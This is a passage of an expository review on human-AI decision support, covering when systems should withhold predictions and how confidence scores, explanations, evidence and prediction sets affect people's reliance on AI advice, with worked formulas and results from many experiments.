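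| Cut-off | Predictions shown | Wrong predictions shown | Cases left to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 17 (17%) | 0 |
| 70% | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 |
| 90% | 50 | 2 (4%) | 50 |

The table leaves out how well the person does on the withheld cases. Suppose the cut-off is 70% and the person accepts every prediction they see. If they get 14 of the 20 withheld cases right, the total correct is 72 + 14 = 86, compared with 83 when the system shows everything. If they get only 9 right, the total is 81.

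*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) traces research on this trade-off back to a 1970 paper by Chow. Its example uses photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, most of which contain no animal. A model scores each photograph from 0 (no animal) to 1 (animal), so its least reliable scores lie between the extremes. Bondi and colleagues looked for the range of scores in which a person should review the photographs, to make the combined answers as accurate as possible while limiting the number reviewed. Their system would classify the remaining photographs without consulting anyone, unlike an advice system.

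They chose a band containing about 1% of the photographs, which would cut the human work from about 302 hours a month to 3. The model was right on 97.8% of the photographs outside the band and 57.7% of those inside it.

### Why uncertainty is the wrong criterion

A model's uncertainty mainly reflects how hard a case is. The designer needs to know whether showing the prediction would improve the person's decision. The answer also depends on how often the person is right without advice and how they respond to it.

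A formula in *Beyond AI advice* makes it possible to calculate the difference. Let $p_H$ be the chance that the person is right alone and $p_A$ the chance that the model is right. Let $h$ be the chance that a person who is wrong switches to right advice, and $f$ the chance that a person who is right switches to wrong advice. If there are two options and the person's errors are unrelated to the model's, showing the advice changes the person's accuracy by

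$$(1-p_H)\,p_A\,h \;-\; p_H\,(1-p_A)\,f .$$

The table shows the results when $h$ is 50% and $f$ is 30%.

| Model's confidence | Person's accuracy alone | Gain | Loss | Effect of showing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 16.5 points | 5.4 points | +11.1 points |
| 60% | 75% | 7.5 points | 9.0 points | −1.5 points |
| 90% | 97% | 1.4 points | 2.9 points | −1.6 points |

A confidence cut-off of 80% would hide the only prediction worth showing and show one that does harm.

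A designer might withhold uncertain predictions because they are more likely to be wrong, or offer help mainly on uncertain cases because people are likely to struggle with them. Which policy is better depends on facts about the person that the uncertainty score does not measure.

The formula assumes that the person's errors and the model's are unrelated, which is often false because both may rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who wrongly treat the advice as independent of what they already know. For example, suppose a doctor thinks pneumonia is 50% likely, and a shadow on an X-ray raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. The model then predicts pneumonia because of the same shadow. If the doctor counts this prediction as new evidence of equal strength, the doctor's odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%, although the evidence supports only 75%.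 In the framework, even people with imperfect judgement benefit from advice when it overlaps little with what they already know.

### The value-of-information rule

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, propose a rule that depends directly on people's errors. For a case with features $x$, let $r_0(x)$ be the expected error of a person who does not see a piece of information, and $r_1(x)$ the expected error of a person who does. The value of the information is

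$$\text{VoI}(x) = r_0(x) - r_1(x).$$

The information might be a model's prediction or the result of a costly test, so the rule allows for a budget $B$, the largest share of cases on which the system may show it. A policy's average error equals the error from never showing anything, minus the value gained on the cases where it shows the information. The best policy therefore starts with the most valuable cases and continues until it reaches the budget or the value falls to zero. Formally, it shows the information if

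$$\text{VoI}(x) \ge \max\{0,\; q_{1-B}\},$$

where $q_{1-B}$ is the value that a share $B$ of cases exceed. If the budget is 30% but the information has positive value on only 20% of cases, the system shows it on 20% and leaves the rest of the budget unused.

Nobody can observe this value for a single decision, because the person either saw the information or did not. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore use judgements of each case from at least two people, one with the information and one without. They train one model to predict errors without the information and another to predict errors with it, then take the difference. The result applies to an average person rather than a particular one. It is valid only if the two groups are comparable and, among cases with the same features, chance determined who saw the information.

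Their preferred method estimates errors separately for each true answer, because advice can reduce one kind of error and increase another. Suppose that 30% of a certain kind of email are fraudulent. Without advice, people miss 40% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flag 10% of the legitimate ones, so their error rate is 12% + 7% = 19%. With advice, they miss 20% and wrongly flag 20%, so their error rate is slightly higher, at 6% + 14% = 20%. If half of these emails were fraudulent, the same advice would reduce the error rate from 25% to 20%.

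A policy that relies on bad estimates can do worse than never showing anything. Because it selects cases with high estimated values, it tends to select those whose value it has overestimated, including some where the advice does harm. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the policy's error rate can exceed that of never showing anything by at most

$$\sqrt{b}\,\varepsilon - \lambda b,$$

where $b$ is the share of cases on which the policy shows the information, $\varepsilon$ is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated values, and $\lambda$ is the threshold. If the policy shows advice on 25% of cases, the typical error is 10 percentage points and the threshold is 5 points, the limit is 5 − 1.25 = 3.75 points. To rule out harm entirely, the typical error would have to be 2.5 points or less. When the budget is generous, the threshold falls to zero and leaves no margin for error.

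Courts pose an extra problem, because a judge who requires cash bail never learns how the arrestee would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that random assignment can partly solve this. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomised whether a judge saw a recommendation from a risk-assessment tool, and analysed 1,891 cases. Randomisation makes the share of arrestees who would behave well without cash bail about the same in both groups. If the judge correctly releases more of these arrestees in one group, he or she must be wrongly requiring bail from fewer. This reveals the difference between the groups' error rates, though not the rates themselves. Repeating the calculation for different kinds of case gives a rule for when to show the recommendation. In the interim data, showing it made no significant difference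 to the judge's overall error rate, but it could still help in some cases and do harm in others.

### Results on emails and images

Giacchetta and colleagues first tested their rule on judgements from earlier experiments. People had classified 1,000 emails as legitimate or fraudulent, with or without a model's label. Others had sorted 1,200 blurry or noisy images into 16 categories, with or without a list of the likely categories.

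| Policy | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Never show the advice | about 0.79 | about 0.77 |
| Always show it | about 0.76 | about 0.85 |
| Value-of-information rule, best budget | about 0.81 (30% budget) | about 0.86 (90% budget) |

They also tried showing advice on the cases a classifier found most uncertain. On emails, this never did better than withholding all advice, and accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew. On images, it matched the value-of-information rule only at budgets of 80% or more, which leave few cases without advice.

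The gain on emails is modest and uncertain. The test set had about 200 emails, a fifth of the data, so two percentage points correspond to about four emails. The researchers trained the model five times but always tested it on the same emails, so their margins of error don't include how much the result might vary with other emails. With larger budgets, the policy showed advice on more emails where it wrongly predicted a benefit, and accuracy fell slightly below what it was when advice was never shown.

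These tests can't show how people respond when advice appears only sometimes, and neither could the retrospective test of the Copilot filter. Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two live studies with a total of 545 people, each of whom classified 20 emails or images. Some participants decided when to request advice, for up to 6 or 14 items, while the learned policy decided for the others.

On images, participants were more accurate with the learned policy (0.80) than when they requested advice themselves (0.77). On emails, there was no significant difference (0.82 with the policy and 0.83 on request). Email participants followed 85% of the advice the policy provided, compared with 96% of the advice they had requested. For images, the figures were 91% and 93%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the email participants had followed all the advice the policy showed them, their accuracy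 would have been 0.85.

People may resist advice they did not ask for, or they may already have a firm answer when it arrives, whereas people who request advice are probably unsure. The studies can't separate these explanations. They also had no groups that always or never received advice, so they don't show whether selective advice works better than either alternative in live use.

### Waiting for the person's own answer

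A system can better predict whether its advice will help if it takes into account what the person would decide without it. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) applies this idea to predictions about criminal defendants awaiting trial. In data from an earlier experiment, people's initial estimates were at least as accurate as an algorithm's in 66% of cases. When a person's initial estimate was more accurate, seeing the algorithm's estimate made the person's estimate worse 32% of the time.

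Noti and Chen trained a classifier on 6,250 earlier predictions to recognise when the algorithm's estimate was likely to be closer to the truth than the person's. They then asked 1,096 people recruited online to estimate how likely each of 50 defendants was to violate the terms of their release. Participants gave their own estimate first and could revise it only if the system then showed them the algorithm's estimate.

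The score for each prediction was 1 minus the squared error. For example, an estimate of 30% for a defendant who complied scores 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | How often they adopted it if it differed from theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the classifier expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
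| Only when it was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 72% |

The classifier made the right choice about 74% of the time. The last row is an upper bound, because no real system could know the outcome in advance. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, and people with the learned policy did slightly worse than that on this measure.

People followed advice much more often when they did not see it every time. This was true even when the advice appeared at random, so better-chosen advice can't be the only explanation. Among participants who saw advice at random, those who happened to see it less often tended to follow it more often (a correlation of −0.23). Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. But the random group scored lower than the group that always saw the advice, so following advice more often does not guarantee better decisions.

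Selective advice also seemed to preserve people's own strengths. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero. People without advice predicted zero 10.5% of the time, and these predictions were more accurate than their average. Participants who always saw the algorithm's estimate almost never predicted zero, but those given advice selectively by the learned policy still did so 11% of the time.

The average score doesn't show how the kinds of errors people made changed. If any estimate above 30% counts as high risk, people rated 23% of compliant defendants high risk under the learned policy, compared with 38% when advice was always shown. But they also rated 51% of violators low risk, up from 42%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

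### Telling people that the system has deferred

In Noti and Chen's design, withholding advice cannot affect the current decision, because the person has already answered. Most systems that withhold advice do so before the person decides. Two experiments suggest that people then behave differently than they would with no system, although evaluations often assume that they behave the same.

Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people 80 photographs that their model had deferred, or left for a person to classify. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both. Participants were right on 61.9% of photographs with only the deferral message, compared with 58.4% with no message. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over photographs with and without the deferral message.

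Showing the prediction did harm because people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same photographs. Without a message, participants' answers matched the model's 69.6% of the time on photographs it had classified correctly and 44.9% of the time on those it had classified wrongly. Correct predictions could therefore change fewer answers than wrong ones could. Compared with no message, showing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong.

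The size of the harm depends on how often the model is right. Bondi and colleagues chose photographs so that the model was right on half of them, which gives an average loss of 1.8 points. The model was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. If the two effects stayed the same, the loss at that rate would be 0.7 points, and showing the prediction would help if the model were right more than 63% of the time. Hiding predictions is therefore easier to justify when the system defers only its least reliable ones.

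Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral message helped because people took it to mean the photograph was difficult, and so concentrated harder. They did not measure how long people spent on each photograph, so this remains a guess.

The message had a less welcome effect in a study of 259 clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked them to treat written cases of acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition had its own treatment.

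Clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one randomly assigned group saw a model's predictions for all three conditions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of any prediction the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. The researchers used the known diagnoses to mark every wrong prediction, plus enough correct ones to make up about 11% of those withheld. The table shows the results for the conditions with potentially harmful predictions.

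| | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The second column of figures shows a share of the cases where the patient did not need the treatment, and the third shows a share of the cases where the patient did. Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the predictions. Jabbour and colleagues note that, for these patients, missing a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

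The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but its cause is less certain because clinicians always began with the cases without AI. Fatigue or practice could explain part of the difference. The comparison between showing and withholding predictions does not have this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to those groups.

### What users infer from silence

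The clinicians may have read the deferral message as a sign that the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues had tried to prevent this by making participants tick a box, before continuing, to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. The researchers also suggest that the visible predictions made the other conditions come to mind more easily.

With many tools, it is reasonable to treat silence as good news. Suppose that 30% of patients have pneumonia, and a tool flags 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who do not. If the tool flags nothing, the chance of pneumonia falls to

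$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 9\%.$$

If a tool shows no prediction because it is too uncertain, the patient's risk might still be 30% or higher. A clinician used to a tool that shows nothing only when the risk is low could easily miss cases when using this one.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, formally model an algorithm that can recommend one of two actions or make no recommendation. How people interpret each of these three outputs depends on the whole rule the algorithm uses to choose among them. For example, if a hiring tool makes recommendations only about bad candidates, a manager can take the absence of a recommendation as an endorsement.

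They divide the effect of an algorithm into two parts. The first is the result if people followed every recommendation and, where there was none, decided as they would if the algorithm did not exist. The second corrects for what people actually do, including how getting no recommendation changes their decisions. Tests that combine old human and model answers measure only the first part. Giacchetta and colleagues' estimates capture how people respond to advice, but not how they respond when a system that sometimes gives advice gives none. A designer would therefore need to collect new data after introducing a selective policy, and again after any large change to it.

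McLaughlin and Spiess also ran an online experiment in which people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The recommendation algorithm varied at random between participants. The best algorithm assumed that people would follow recommendations only when they were uncertain. People who used it made better decisions than either people without help or the best algorithm alone.

Familiarity with AI tools may reduce misunderstandings. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, withholding predictions raised the rate of missed treatments by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice, but by 2 points among those who had. This analysis was exploratory, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

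Withholding advice can also affect how people treat the next piece of advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. One group received advice every time. The other group was told that the system would advise only when its input was likely to help, and twice saw the message "No advice available." The researchers chose those two occasions at random, so the missing advice carried no information. They measured how often people accepted advice on the last two decisions.

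Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly, acceptance of advice was 53% in the selective group and 38% in the group that always received advice. Among everyone else it was 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Measured skill did not explain the pattern, so people's confidence in their own ability seems to matter more. On questions that the 115 had first answered wrongly, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session in the group that always received advice, but did not fall in the selective group.

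Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing advice with one's own judgement. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort with selective advice (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6), but the researchers estimate that this reduction raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a difference of about 15. The comparison group may also have become less receptive because it saw advice on the two occasions when the selective group saw none, and on those occasions the advice could be to replace a good answer with an equally good one. The researchers found no sign that such disagreements reduced acceptance. Even so, the experiment compared withholding advice with giving advice that was sometimes pointless, and withholding it might help less if the advice were useful.

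## How confidence, explanations and alternatives are displayed

A system can show a prediction with a confidence score, an explanation, supporting evidence or other possible answers. A format is useful if it helps people reject wrong predictions without making them reject right ones. Many formats don't do this because they only make people more or less likely to accept predictions in general, whether right or wrong.

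### Confidence scores

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on 10 puzzles. The label fitted the advice on 8 puzzles, with high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice. It was misleading on 7 puzzles and medium on 5.

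The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the label fitted and by 2 points where it was misleading. The paper reports people's responses as odds, which the table converts to percentages.

| Confidence label | People with a wrong answer who switched to right advice | People with a right answer who gave it up after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 65% | 32% |
| Medium | 41% | 7% |
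| Low | 14% | 12% |

A high-confidence label made people more likely to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong, so the label helped only when the advice was right.

The fitting labels, which Fregosi and colleagues call "well-calibrated", were better than calibrated because high confidence always meant a right answer. A calibrated system still gets some of its high-confidence answers wrong, and the score makes people more likely to accept those errors. Every participant saw both fitting and misleading labels from the same system, so the experiment doesn't compare a calibrated system with a miscalibrated one. Everyone also got the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the differences between labels may come from the puzzles. This is especially true of the medium label, which looks best in the table but appeared on only five puzzles.

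Rescaling a model's confidence scores can correct poor calibration, but it doesn't change which answers score higher than others, so the scores separate right answers from wrong ones no better than before. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that better calibration did not necessarily identify more of a model's errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues) tested GPT-5-mini on three sets of questions about detecting deception and found that none of its confidence measures separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones better than chance.

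People need a confidence score most when they disagree with the system. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI agents. On bonus questions, each team made its own guess, saw answers from two agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. When people and agents disagreed, the agents' confidence predicted who was right little better than chance. This may be because confidence mainly reflects how hard a question is, and people often already know the answers to the easy ones.

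### What a model's wording conveys

Chatbots usually show no confidence score, so people judge how sure the system is from its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information this loses. They showed 122 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now old models, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. When one answer was right and another was wrong, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, while people's estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time.

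In a second experiment, with 179 people, the models' explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People adjusted their estimates accordingly. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates for explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. These estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones than estimates based on the models' usual wording.

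Even so, matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to choose a better one. Matched wording is likely to help more when readers can look something up or ask a colleague.

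Matching wording to confidence also requires the model to use its hedges consistently. If a model always used "perhaps" at the same level of confidence, readers could learn what it meant, even if most people use the word when they are less sure. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. It estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by generating more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted the sentence. For each hedge, it then averaged the model's confidence over the sentences that contained the hedge.

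This average differed from the model's confidence in a sentence by 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions from the same set, depending on the model, and by 12 to 29 points on questions from a different set. The order of the hedges, from least to most confident, seemed fairly stable across tasks, but for most models much of this stability came from counting the absence of a hedge as a category. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for one model, Qwen3-32B. A reader can therefore learn more from whether such a model hedges at all than from whether it writes "probably" or "I think".

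Readers also differ in how they interpret the same phrase. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages how confident an AI model seemed in 80 answers per language. Participants gave a lower and an upper limit for the model's confidence in each answer, which averaged 22 to 29 percentage points apart. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the least certain phrases than speakers of the other languages, while Japanese speakers read less into the most certain ones. A phrase that conveys the right level of confidence to English readers may mislead others when translated.

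Terranova and colleagues compared four signals of a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities that models assigned internally to each option were the best calibrated, followed by how often a model repeated its answer over several attempts, then its hedges, and last the percentages it wrote when asked for its confidence. A designer who wants to show a number instead of a hedge should therefore prefer one computed from internal probabilities or repeated answers.

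### Why explanations often fail to expose errors

In principle, an explanation should let people judge each answer on its merits, which a confidence score cannot do. If a model predicts pneumonia because of a shadow that the radiologist recognises as a scar, the radiologist can see the mistake from the explanation. The radiologist has good reason to accept the prediction if the shadow is what they would have looked for themselves.

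*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it was wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that this is not inevitable, because people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and an explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough.

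Explanations probably persuade more than they inform. The model that gave a wrong answer usually also generates the explanation, which supports that answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, longer explanations raised people's confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, add that many explanations come from a second, simpler model that only approximates the first. They argue that if the simpler model matched the original exactly, the original would no longer need explaining. Such an explanation may look sound even though it describes a different model from the one that made the prediction.

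Some researchers conclude that experts should verify a system's outputs instead of trying to explain them afterwards. But an explanation can help experts verify an output even if it misdescribes the model. For example, a valid proof shows that an answer is right, however the model arrived at it.

Recent experiments suggest that the effect depends on the task. In the first study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people tried to find the missing panel in visual patterns. They answered alone, then after seeing a model's prediction, then after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

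The second study used the same kind of puzzle, with predictions that were right 60% of the time, and randomly assigned 100 people to different formats for displaying them. People who saw a written explanation accepted 84.2% of right predictions and corrected 16.2% of wrong ones. People who saw the model's probability for each option accepted 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. These differences could be due to chance, and no format gave significantly higher accuracy than the prediction alone.

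In a third study, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The predictions were again right 60% of the time.

| Shown with the prediction | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
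| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the language model's explanations helped people accept more right predictions and correct more wrong ones. Only the group that saw them scored above the 60% that anyone could have achieved by accepting every prediction. People still left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

The most likely reason for the contrast is that people can check a logical argument step by step as they read it, but have to compare a written account of a visual pattern with the picture. The explanations also came from different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the visual puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT, so their quality may have mattered too. Each group had only 20 people. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction on the LSAT, so one of them is probably wrong, although the difference in accuracy is large.

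The effect of an explanation also seems to depend on what it cites. In the trivia tournament, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an agent's explanation cited specific clues from the question. Gor and colleagues also found that people trusted explanations that contained quotations or wording close to the question, but coherent reasoning was a better sign that the agent was right. People may therefore trust an explanation because it appears to contain evidence, without checking that evidence.

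### When checking is cheaper than solving

Suppose that solving a problem takes $S$ minutes and checking an explanation takes $V$ minutes. The person rejects a share $f$ of the predictions after checking them and then solves those problems alone. Checking takes $V + fS$ minutes on average, which is less than solving every problem if

$$V < (1-f)\,S .$$

If a problem takes 10 minutes to solve and the person rejects 20% of predictions and solves those problems themselves, checking saves time on average only if it takes less than 8 minutes. An explanation that takes 9 minutes to check properly makes the person slower than having no explanation. People can also accept the prediction without checking, which takes no time, so few will probably do a check that is only slightly quicker than solving the problem.

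A prediction is quick to check when its explanation contains something a person can test without redoing the work. For example, checking a sudoku solution takes much less time than finding it, and a reader can compare a claim with a quoted passage in seconds. Xu and colleagues found that AI suggestions helped most when they made verification easier, such as by narrowing a long text down to one hypothesis. On tedious tasks, people sometimes used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut without verifying it.

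A heatmap on a medical image is much harder to test. It marks the areas that most influenced the prediction, but only someone who can read the image can tell whether those areas justify the diagnosis. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 15 predictions about skin lesions to 418 people in the UK. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap, and these could conflict. One prediction had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of 11.

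Before the task, participants saw one of five introductions to the system. Only one reliably improved the match between their ratings of individual predictions and the system's performance. It showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same lesion could change the prediction a great deal. The ratings did not become more accurate over the 15 cases. Ventura and colleagues asked participants about trust and accuracy but did not ask them to accept or reject a diagnosis, so whether this introduction improves actual decisions is unknown.

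### Evidence without a verdict

If people can check evidence quickly but are too easily swayed by a system's verdict, the system could show only the evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on sentences written by Google's Gemini model. People recruited online judged whether each sentence was accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. One group of participants had no assistance, and nine others each saw different parts of the assistant's output.

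The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its verdict was right on only 60.5% of them, so people had good reason to question it. Only the group that saw search results and quotations was significantly more accurate overall than the unassisted group. It judged 79.3% of sentences correctly when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted group. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

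People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did better when the assistant was right (86%), but significantly worse than the unassisted group when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Adding a confidence score did not prevent the harm, even though the scores were fairly well calibrated and participants had been warned that the verdict could be wrong. Showing only a verdict and a confidence score also led to over-reliance.

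Showing people two arguments for opposite verdicts side by side neither helped nor harmed them. They may have ignored the arguments. Search results without selected quotations also made no significant difference, which suggests that people benefited when someone picked out the relevant passage.

There is strong evidence that people over-rely on full explanations, but the benefit of showing evidence alone is less certain. Even if no format helped, nine comparisons would have roughly a one in three chance of producing at least one statistically significant result. Jain and colleagues also point out that the evidence may have been sound in many cases where the verdict was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to misleading quotations.

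In a further round, the researchers used the assistant's verdict when it was confident and otherwise took a majority vote of people who were shown evidence. This combination was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone and 89.3% for a combination with unassisted people. The unassisted votes came from an earlier round, so practice may explain part of the 2-point difference between the two combinations.

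Practice later changed the results. When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, unassisted accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy. A format that helps beginners may therefore need to change as they improve.

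### Several candidate answers

A list of possible answers might keep people from fixing on one wrong prediction, though people in one study tended to settle on the first answer even when the second was right. In that study, a 2026 follow-up that covered more tasks, Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The questions were those on which the model was least confident, on subjects from science to deception. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, but the second increase could be due to chance.

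Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing three answers in random order without the model's confidence. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions and took the most common answer among three people for each question. Where Claude Sonnet was wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without assistance and 20.6% with it. Where Sonnet was right, assistance raised people's accuracy by 7.3 points. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, even though people caught far fewer of the model's errors.

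People often missed the right answer when it was on the list. On one set of questions about deception by AI models, they chose it 11% of the time when the model's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right. The researchers did not treat the comparison between assisted and unassisted people as a causal estimate. On two of the eight sets of questions, the model that wrote the candidates could not search the web, but the version used to classify questions as right or wrong could. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but nothing in the results suggests that a longer list solves the problem.

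Candidates can also do harm when they match a person's wrong answer. In the trivia tournament, teams usually used a right answer from an agent. But when one agent confirmed a team's wrong guess, the team missed the other agent's right answer 64.5% of the time. People seem to count such agreement as an independent second opinion.

### Prediction sets

The lists in these experiments had a fixed length, but in a prediction set the number of answers varies with the model's uncertainty. The usual way to build a prediction set is conformal prediction, which uses past cases with known answers to choose how many answers to include.

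Suppose a model identifies animals in photographs, and a designer wants to show sets of species that contain the right one 95% of the time. The designer takes 19 photographs that the model was not trained on. Each photograph's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right species. If the model gave a fox a 70% chance of being a fox, the score is 0.30. Suppose the highest of the 19 scores is 0.88.

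If a new photograph comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest. In the other 95% of cases, the right species scores at most 0.88, which means its probability is at least 12%. The set should therefore include every species with a probability of 12% or more.

| Species | Photograph A | Photograph B |
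|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 55% | 93% |
| Husky | 30% | 4% |
| Coyote | 13% | 2% |
| Fox | 2% | 1% |
| **Prediction set** | **Wolf, husky, coyote** | **Wolf** |

The method works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the cut-off comes from the model's record. Designers use many more than 19 cases, since the cut-off from a small sample can be far too strict or too loose. The 95% is an average over all photographs, so sets for a rare species could leave out the right answer much more often. The guarantee also fails if new photographs differ from the old ones, for example because someone has moved the camera.

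*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports experimental evidence that prediction sets can help people make better decisions. In an earlier test, the experimenters picked images to highlight cases where the model's top prediction was wrong or the set was small, so the results could not show how well the sets work on ordinary cases. Sets have an advantage over the lists that Xu and Shi tested because a set's length varies, and users can take a long set as a sign that the model is unsure and a single answer as a sign that it is confident.

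But *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined, whereas a calibrated probability can be combined directly with the harm each mistake would cause. For photograph A, the set alone doesn't show that a husky is more than twice as likely as a coyote, which matters to someone deciding whether to send a ranger to catch a lost dog.

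One solution, which Straitouri and colleagues proposed in 2023, is to let experts choose only from the prediction set and to tune the set's coverage to the expert. Suppose the set contains the right species 95% of the time, and the expert picks it in 85% of those cases. Overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.85, or 81%. If shorter sets with 80% coverage raise the expert's success rate within the set to 95%, accuracy falls to 76%, because the right answer is missing too often. If longer sets with 99% coverage lower that success rate to 78%, accuracy is 77%. The best coverage therefore depends on how well the expert can choose among the remaining options. However, the expert cannot override a set that omits the right answer.

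### Pointing to a decision without naming an answer

A system can show even less by marking a decision as important without suggesting an answer. In *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players, including 36 with master titles, from 55 countries. In some games, players saw the best move at certain critical moments. In others, they saw only a signal that the moment was critical, and in the rest they had no help.

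Players did better with either kind of help than on their own. Naming the move led to better decisions at the critical moment, but players made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. The signal alone improved the immediate decision less, but players also played better afterwards. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of naming the move from the signal alone, while weaker players gained less because they often could not find the move themselves.

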